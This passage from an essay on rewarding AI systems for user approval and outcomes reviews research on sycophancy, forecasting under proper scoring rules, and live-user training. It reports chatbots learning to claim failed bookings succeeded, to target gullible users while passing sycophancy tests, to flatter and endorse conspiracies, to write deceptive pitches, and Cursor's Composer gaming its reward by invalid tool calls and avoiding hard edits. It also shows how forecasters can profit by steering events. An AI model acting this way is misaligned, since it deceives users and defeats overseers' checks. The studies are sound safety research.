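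In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In a setting modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. In a third, it learned to agree with any political opinion, however extreme.

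In the fourth setting, the ratings are closer to an outcome grade. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. These ratings came after the user had acted but before the harm appeared, so the short delay made the incentive worse. Williams and colleagues call this part of the set-up unrealistic.

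In a further experiment with the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users easy to exploit, while the other 98% gave good ratings to sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions did not call them gullible, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

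A developer who looked only at average scores would therefore have missed the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the test scores. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

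The study's main weakness is that its simulated users were designed to reward harmful answers. The study shows that a model can learn through training to find and target such users if they exist, but not how many real users are like them. Williams and colleagues chose not to test real people because of the cost and the ethical problems.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

Less than six months after that study appeared, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It began the release on April 24, and by April 27 it could see that the chatbot was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It withdrew the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI.

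OpenAI later said that its main reward had been keeping sycophancy in check and that the new changes together had weakened that reward's influence. It thought that thumbs data had probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer training data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated these causes. The episode is good evidence that a widely used system can become sycophantic when its training gives users' approval more weight, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

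Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial used much the same kind of signal as the training, so it was likely to miss the same fault. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems of this kind as a reason to hold a model back, even when users like it.

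### What flattery does to the person who rates it

Sycophancy continued after that update. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The Decoder described one such case, in which somebody had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply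 explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng's group then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the participant's behaviour and another to criticise it.

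| Effect of the flattering version, compared with the critical one | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of the answers' quality | about 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. Their belief that they were right rose by 43% and 62%, and their willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those written after a critical reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

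Some participants who received flattery called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they were not knowingly giving it credit for being nice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on them. Asking users to rate more carefully is therefore a hard way to correct the problem, because they don't know their ratings are skewed.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants often took a neutral reply as approval. They measured what people intended to do and what they wrote, but did not follow the relationships afterward. In the imagined quarrels, a large group of outsiders had already judged the participant's side to be wrong. The live chats had no such verdict on each quarrel, so they are stronger evidence that flattery changed people's minds than that it misled them.

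### Approval now, regret later

To compare approval with later outcomes, researchers need cases where users came back. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest overall rate of disempowerment potential, about 8%.

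The ratings came from more than 500,000 other conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whichever of the three risks was involved. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had messaged partners, relatives or people they were dating, using words that Claude drafted or coached them to write. Many, including one who wrote "It wasn't me," immediately regretted sending the messages.

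Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average. In another group of about 50 cases, users had accepted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the theories afterwards, so they would probably rate the conversations as favourably later as they did at first.

This comparison is less direct than a study that asks the same person twice. A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different answer. The classifiers often identified regretted actions from users' expressions of regret, so some of the drop in ratings follows from how the researchers found the cases. The classifiers could also detect only regret that people expressed to Claude in the same conversation.

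Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which supplies the reward in RLHF. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, for example by asking Claude to make a personal decision. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The share of kept answers that were disempowering hardly changed as they sampled more. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Users seemed to prefer disempowering answers, and the model didn't favour them, but it didn't consistently penalise them either, so training on its scores would be unlikely to remove them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

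### Giving the rater more to go on

Most of these raters had only a few minutes, saw only half of what happened, or had a personal stake in the answer. Christiano's overseer, with hours to think and assistants to help him, would catch many of the errors they missed. Wen and colleagues list ways researchers have tried to help raters, such as splitting a task into parts that are easier to check, generating tests for a program, having a model write critiques, and having two models debate the answer. They add that most of this work hasn't tested whether these methods help raters catch subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval encourages.

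In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy reached 72% only when both the rater and the model answering the questions had the full story. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a better-informed rater from that of a better-informed answerer, and its rater was a reward model, not a person. When Wen's group rewarded their models for being correct, as a perfect rater would, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

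Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they used a second AI to filter the conversations in their simulated training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and discarded those it judged harmful before training, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to flag as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that were left.

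How much a stronger rater can achieve depends on what she can check. With an hour and a web browser, she can find out whether a booking exists. But when she rates advice about a quarrel, she usually has only one side of the story, and can't learn the other by spending more time. She needs information about what happens after the advice is given, which Liang and colleagues tried to provide by simulating the consequences. Even a good rater is useful only if the developer gives her judgement enough weight, which OpenAI did not do with its expert testers.

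## Grading forecasts by whether they come true

A forecast is the easiest kind of answer to grade by its outcome. If an assistant puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, the grade depends only on that number and whether it rains. Tricks that work on raters, such as sounding convincing, don't improve the grade. But when people act on a forecast, they can change the event, and therefore the grade.

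### Why honest forecasts score best

The usual grade is the Brier score, the squared gap between the announced probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a loss, so lower is better:

Brier loss = (p − y)²

Suppose the event's true probability is q. The loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² otherwise, so the expected loss is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

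The first part is zero when p equals q and positive for any other forecast. If the forecaster can't affect q, it can change only the first part, so it does best by announcing q. When the chance of rain is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Some natural rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, without squaring, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. The logarithmic score, which Cohen and colleagues used in one of their sealed-room designs, is strictly proper.

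The second part of the expected loss, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The argument for honesty assumes this part is fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

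### Language models trained on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier loss to train a language model. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date while trading was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability p and received −(p − y)² as its reward, where y was 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. It trained on each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned how events turned out. A larger run added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

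The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The researchers also removed questions if the headlines gave away later events.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

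Forecasting 50% every time would give a penalty of 0.25. Calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time and probably at least ten times larger, but remained well behind the market. Its disagreements with the market still contained some information. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

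A strictly proper score was not enough to make the model's forecasts honest. A common version of the training rule from the television example also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of rewards within the group. When Turtel and colleagues used that version, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a zero probability that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for that.

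Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explained the overconfidence by generalising an earlier result for yes-or-no questions. In a large group, dividing by the spread has the same effect as replacing the true probability of each outcome, q(k), with a distorted one:

distorted probability of k ∝ q(k) / (spread of scores if k happens)

Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's sampled forecasts cluster closely around 90%. Their scores differ only slightly if the event happens, and about nine times as much if it doesn't. The division therefore shrinks the rare, large losses most, and by this formula it pushes the model's forecast from 90% towards about 99%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities with little change in how often the outcome the model rated most likely actually happened.

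Ye and colleagues' own system learned to search for evidence as well as to forecast. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, and had it revisit each event on several dates using only news published by then. Its loss on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These figures are sums of the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624, and the crowd still forecast better than the trained model. The researchers also swapped articles between the trained and untrained models, and found that better searching reduced the loss by 0.011 to 0.016 and better use of the same articles reduced it by about 0.06.

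One version kept a notebook from one date to the next and did slightly worse. Ye and colleagues think this may be because they rewarded each forecast separately, and so gave no reward for notes that improved later forecasts. This is a drawback of a short optimisation horizon.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes a similar project by Mantic, which builds forecasting systems. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, with the Brier score as the reward. On a scale where 0 means always saying 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points. The test questions came from spring 2025, but the training questions ran until December 2025, so some of the improvement may come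 from what the model learned about later events.

Other developers avoid leaked answers by using questions that are still open. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training only on questions that resolve after the model has finished forecasting, so it can't find the answer on the web. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and assigns the rewards as events resolve.

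The choice of score affects what the model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained on several proper scores, using 965 held-out questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier loss and calibration error than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier loss, and the logarithmic score gave the best calibration. When the model has to name an answer as well as a probability, the Brier score gives it little reason to guess on hard questions, since a wrong answer with very low confidence loses almost no reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) added a reward for correct answers. The model then replied "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses instead. This improved its accuracy without harming its Brier score.

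AI forecasters in general are now close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025. Markets are harder to beat. Among ForecastBench entrants that had been given a market price, Dominus (2026) found none that significantly improved on it. These results are little evidence about outcome training, because Mantic noted in March 2026 that the most successful tournament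 systems had used general models without special training in forecasting.

### When the forecast changes the event

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible in principle, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the reply that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after everyone has heard it. Researchers call such a forecast self-consistent, or a fixed point, but a forecaster won't necessarily choose it.

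Suppose a respected AI system announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react. The numbers are invented. If the system announces 0, the chance of a run is 10%; if it announces 1, the chance is 90%; and in between it rises in a straight line:

chance of a run = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Putting this chance into the formula for the expected Brier loss gives:

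(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Announced p | Chance of a run | Cost of being wrong, (p − q)² | Cost of unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. Announcing 0 or 1 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty because the forecast is ten points out, but removes 0.16 because the bank's fate becomes easier to predict. The two extremes earn the same expected score, although the bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other, so the reward doesn't favour saving it. Unlike a reward for sales, which measures what shoppers do, the Brier score doesn't measure anything the depositors do, but it still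 gives the system a control incentive over them.

The size of the influence matters. Write α for the slope, which is 0.8 here, and keep the self-consistent forecast at 0.5. The expected loss is then:

0.25 + (1 − 2α)(p − 0.5)²

In this symmetrical case, the honest forecast scores best when the slope is below 0.5 and worst when it is above 0.5. When the self-consistent forecast isn't 50%, even a weak influence moves the best-scoring announcement away from it. With a slope of 0.2 and a self-consistent forecast of 30%, the system scores best by announcing about 23%, which makes the real chance about 29%.

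### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They assumed that the forecaster knows exactly how each announcement would change the probabilities and makes the announcement with the highest expected score. The person setting the score doesn't know this relationship. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores better. If the relationship is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

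They also limited how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, their bound comes to:

|announced p − actual chance| ≤ α × |p − 0.5|

Here α is the steepest slope anywhere. If moving the announcement from 0 to 100% would change the event's chance by only two percentage points, at a steady rate, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most one point. Compared with an honest announcement, it changes the event's chance by at most about a fiftieth of a point, which is negligible in practice. The forecast has no influence when the event is already over, when nobody reads the forecast before the event, or when readers can't affect the event, as with tomorrow's rain.

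When a forecast's influence on a yes-or-no event is stronger but has a known limit, a score can be designed to bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, but it makes the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they proved that every rule with such a small error has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

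Even if forecasts were guaranteed to be self-consistent, more than one could qualify. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. A strictly proper score never favours 60%, and the Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally. Self-consistent forecasts can also be uninformative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples that match the resulting probabilities perfectly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

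The training method can matter more than the score. In supervised learning, the developer treats each outcome as given and adjusts the forecast towards it. If the system announces 30% in the bank example, the chance of a run is 34%. Training moves the forecast towards 34%, which raises the chance to 37.2%, and this continues until both reach 50%. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of different announcements. The average penalty is 0.244 for announcing 40% and 0.196 for announcing 20%, so training favours 20%, and the forecast keeps falling to 0. Oesterheld and colleagues found that supervised learning leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, while the policy gradients common in reinforcement learning push towards the highest score, including any gain from influencing the outcome. Turtel's group, Ye's group and Mantic all used reinforcement learning. This was harmless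 because the model's forecasts had no effect on the events, but the same method could teach a widely read forecaster to steer them.

### Making forecasters compete

One way to remove this influence is to ask what would happen under each decision the reader might take. If depositors affect the bank only by withdrawing their money or leaving it, the system can give a probability for each case, and neither probability depends on which they choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains why this creates a new problem. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and must choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the manager chooses A and the adviser's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the adviser claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875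 because B's failure is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the manager never tries A. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the manager always takes the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove a single adviser's incentive to lie in this way.

Hudson proposes using two or more advisers and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the manager towards an easily predicted plan, because that improves everyone's score equally. The manager believes the most favourable forecast for each plan. If one adviser says 20% for plan A and the other honestly says 50%, the manager chooses A, and the expected loss is 0.34 for the liar and 0.25 for the honest adviser. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth.

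Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs, the manager takes the best plan and the forecasts for that plan are honest. No symmetrical rule without this zero-sum competition can give the same guarantee. The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities and that the manager follows the decision rule. Advisers may still misstate the chances of plans that nobody tries, but the manager can discourage this by sometimes choosing at random. The plans also need enough detail, because a forecast can still influence anything they leave open, such as what a diner orders when the plan is only "go to this restaurant".

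Competition without conditional forecasts isn't enough. In the bank example, suppose depositors see one system's forecast of 0 but not its rival's forecast of 0.5. The chance of a run falls to 10%, so the first system's expected loss is 0.10 and its rival's is 0.25. The first system wins by moving the chance of a run away from its rival's forecast.

### Whether trained models have learned to do this

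The clearest evidence that training can produce self-serving forecasts comes from Hudson's experiments with small neural networks, which had to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training calculation accounted for how each forecast would change a simulated user's decision. Without competition, the networks learned to steer the user towards actions with predictable outcomes. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's benefit stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented this and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. However, Hudson supplied the link between forecast and decision that the networks exploited.

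None of the language-model studies described here reports such behaviour, and their training gave the models little or no opportunity for it. Most of the studies used events that were already over. *FutureWorld* used questions that were still open, but it rewards stored forecasts whether or not anyone has acted on them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that training a model on historical data gives it no incentive to account for its own influence, so its behaviour once many people rely on it depends on how it generalises. A model that had learned to search for the forecast with the best expected score might apply the same search to events it could affect. Hudson adds that selection can have the same result without such training. If a company runs several forecasting services and keeps whichever scores best on live events, it may keep the one whose forecasts do most to make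 events predictable.

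## Grading advice by what readers later do or gain

Advice has effects only if someone acts on it, so grading it by outcomes requires measuring something the reader does or experiences, whereas a developer can grade a forecast without knowing anything about its readers. Developers and researchers have used the following measures, or simulated versions of them.

| Measure | Usual delay | What it can miss |
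| --- | --- | --- |
| A click | Seconds | Whether the page was worth opening |
| A purchase | Minutes to days | Whether the product suits the buyer |
| A vote | Days to months | Whether the candidate keeps the promises |
| Another message | Minutes | Whether the first answer should have been enough |
| A return visit | Days | Whether the reader came back for help or for flattery |
| Code left in place | About an hour | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
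| A report of benefit | Weeks | Whether the advice caused the benefit |

### Clicks, purchases and votes

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text and was trained using readers' clicks. Advertisers had often run several wordings of an ad with the same picture and target audience. The researchers used these records to train a reward model to predict which wording would get more clicks per view, then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads.

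Purchases would have been closer to what the advertisers wanted, but Jiang and colleagues found them too rare and noisy to use. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a system that selects ads. Training it directly on "conversions", such as purchases, was unstable because there were so few. Purchase data also doesn't show whether buyers were glad they bought something.

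El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what else a model learns when its reward depends on winning over an audience. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, the model wrote two pitches from the same description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who compared the pitches and each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

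Afterwards, GPT-4o checked new messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. These are the results for the second version. The middle column gives the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Contests won | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
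| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the trade-off is less clear than this suggests because the two figures come from different versions of the training. The sales figure is the number of percentage points above an even split. The deception figure is a relative rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became less deceptive. The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from Qwen's social media posts, where engagement rose most and disinformation nearly tripled.

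The simulated customers chose right after reading the pitches and never saw the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, which the description didn't mention, and no customer could have caught it. Rewarding a purchase made at that point has much the same weakness as rewarding approval at reading time. If the grade had also counted returned goods, some false claims would have lowered the model's reward. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product text, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

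### Staying and coming back

Some products aim at engagement itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as whether they would send another message within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy despite heavy filtering, and in the end Meta used only two of the predictions, whether a user would send another message and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to select training examples. In seven-day trials, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

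A reader who sends another message after getting advice may have found it useful, or may be writing again because it didn't help. Another message is a reasonable sign of success for entertainment, because people enjoy it while it lasts.

Return visits reflect more of the reader's experience, but flattery can increase them, just as it can raise users' immediate ratings. In experiments by Cheng's group, participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot than to the critical one. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update had done best in trials because users returned more often.

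That August, OpenAI said it was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT's answers prove useful in the long run, as well as whether users like them at first. Geekflare reported that the company still considered frequent visits a stronger sign of value than long sessions. Value is much harder to record than visits or minutes, but the OpenAI executive Simo wrote in a plan for 2026, *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, that ChatGPT should be the app that delivers the most value, not the one people spend the most time on.

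### Code that users keep

Programmers show more clearly what they think of an answer by keeping, changing or deleting it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, began with a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training it on which suggestions people accepted or rejected. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so data are plentiful, but accepting a suggestion takes only a glance and a key press.

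In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the responses of live users. Each round works like this:

1. Cursor puts a version of Composer into service and records how users respond.
2. It converts the responses into rewards and updates the model.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
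4. It releases the new version, about five hours after the round began.

In a trial of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad grades. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. To use invented numbers, if a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, attempting the edit earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

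The second exploit was harder to recognise because users often want clarifying questions. Composer learned to ask them instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of replies with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In both cases, the remaining edits could look better on average only because Composer had stopped attempting the hard ones.

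Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because people with real work to do will complain. But people can only complain about faults they notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that is discovered a year later still counts as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will then be judging finished work.

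### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

Clarifying questions were a way of dodging a grade for Composer, but they can also be the most useful reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, designed a reward that gives credit for a question when it improves the rest of the conversation:

reward for a reply = E[value of the whole conversation, given that reply]

value = task success + interactivity − penalty for length

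To estimate this average, a language model simulates the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The simulated user has a goal, such as writing a particular article or solving a programming problem. Task success measures how closely the final result matches a reference answer, and another language model scores interactivity.

In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote the function immediately and added steps to remove punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured this answer because it looked complete. A reward that took the next two turns into account favoured a reply that first asked what the user wanted, because that conversation ended with working code.

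Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while the untrained model solved 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model and the work took 10.4% less time. But the model also learned to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

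The simulation removes the delay because the computer can run the next turns immediately. How well it works depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one, and Cursor says it trains on live users because users are hard to simulate. The simulation also stops when the conversation ends, when the user has a document but nobody has read it.

### Whether following advice helps

For advice about health or relationships, the most relevant outcome is how the reader is doing weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report whether they had followed its advice and to answer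 questions about their well-being.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, with a difference of −0.02 on the study's scale and an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Immediately after the conversation, they felt slightly worse than the control group. If the developer had graded these conversations by whether people followed the advice, they would have looked like a success. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't establish whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

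The study by Luettgau and colleagues also shows how easily a developer could credit advice for improvement it didn't cause. Among people who discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. This gap is weak evidence that the advice worked, because the gap was 0.17 in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that some participants reported whatever they thought the study expected. If so, a model trained on reported improvement would learn to repeat whatever it had happened to say to motivated people.

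Random assignment avoids this problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o access to personal details for a randomly chosen half of the advice conversations. Access raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up by 0.05. This is good evidence that the details made a difference, although well-being in the group with access was no higher than in the control group.

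### How many conversations a small effect takes

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a chatbot can assign users to them at random and ask how they are a few weeks later. Let d be the true difference between the versions, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much reports vary from person to person. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the developer needs about this many reports for each version:

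n ≈ 16 / d²

| True difference, d | Reports per version | Conversations per version if one user in ten reports back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 64,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 400,000 |

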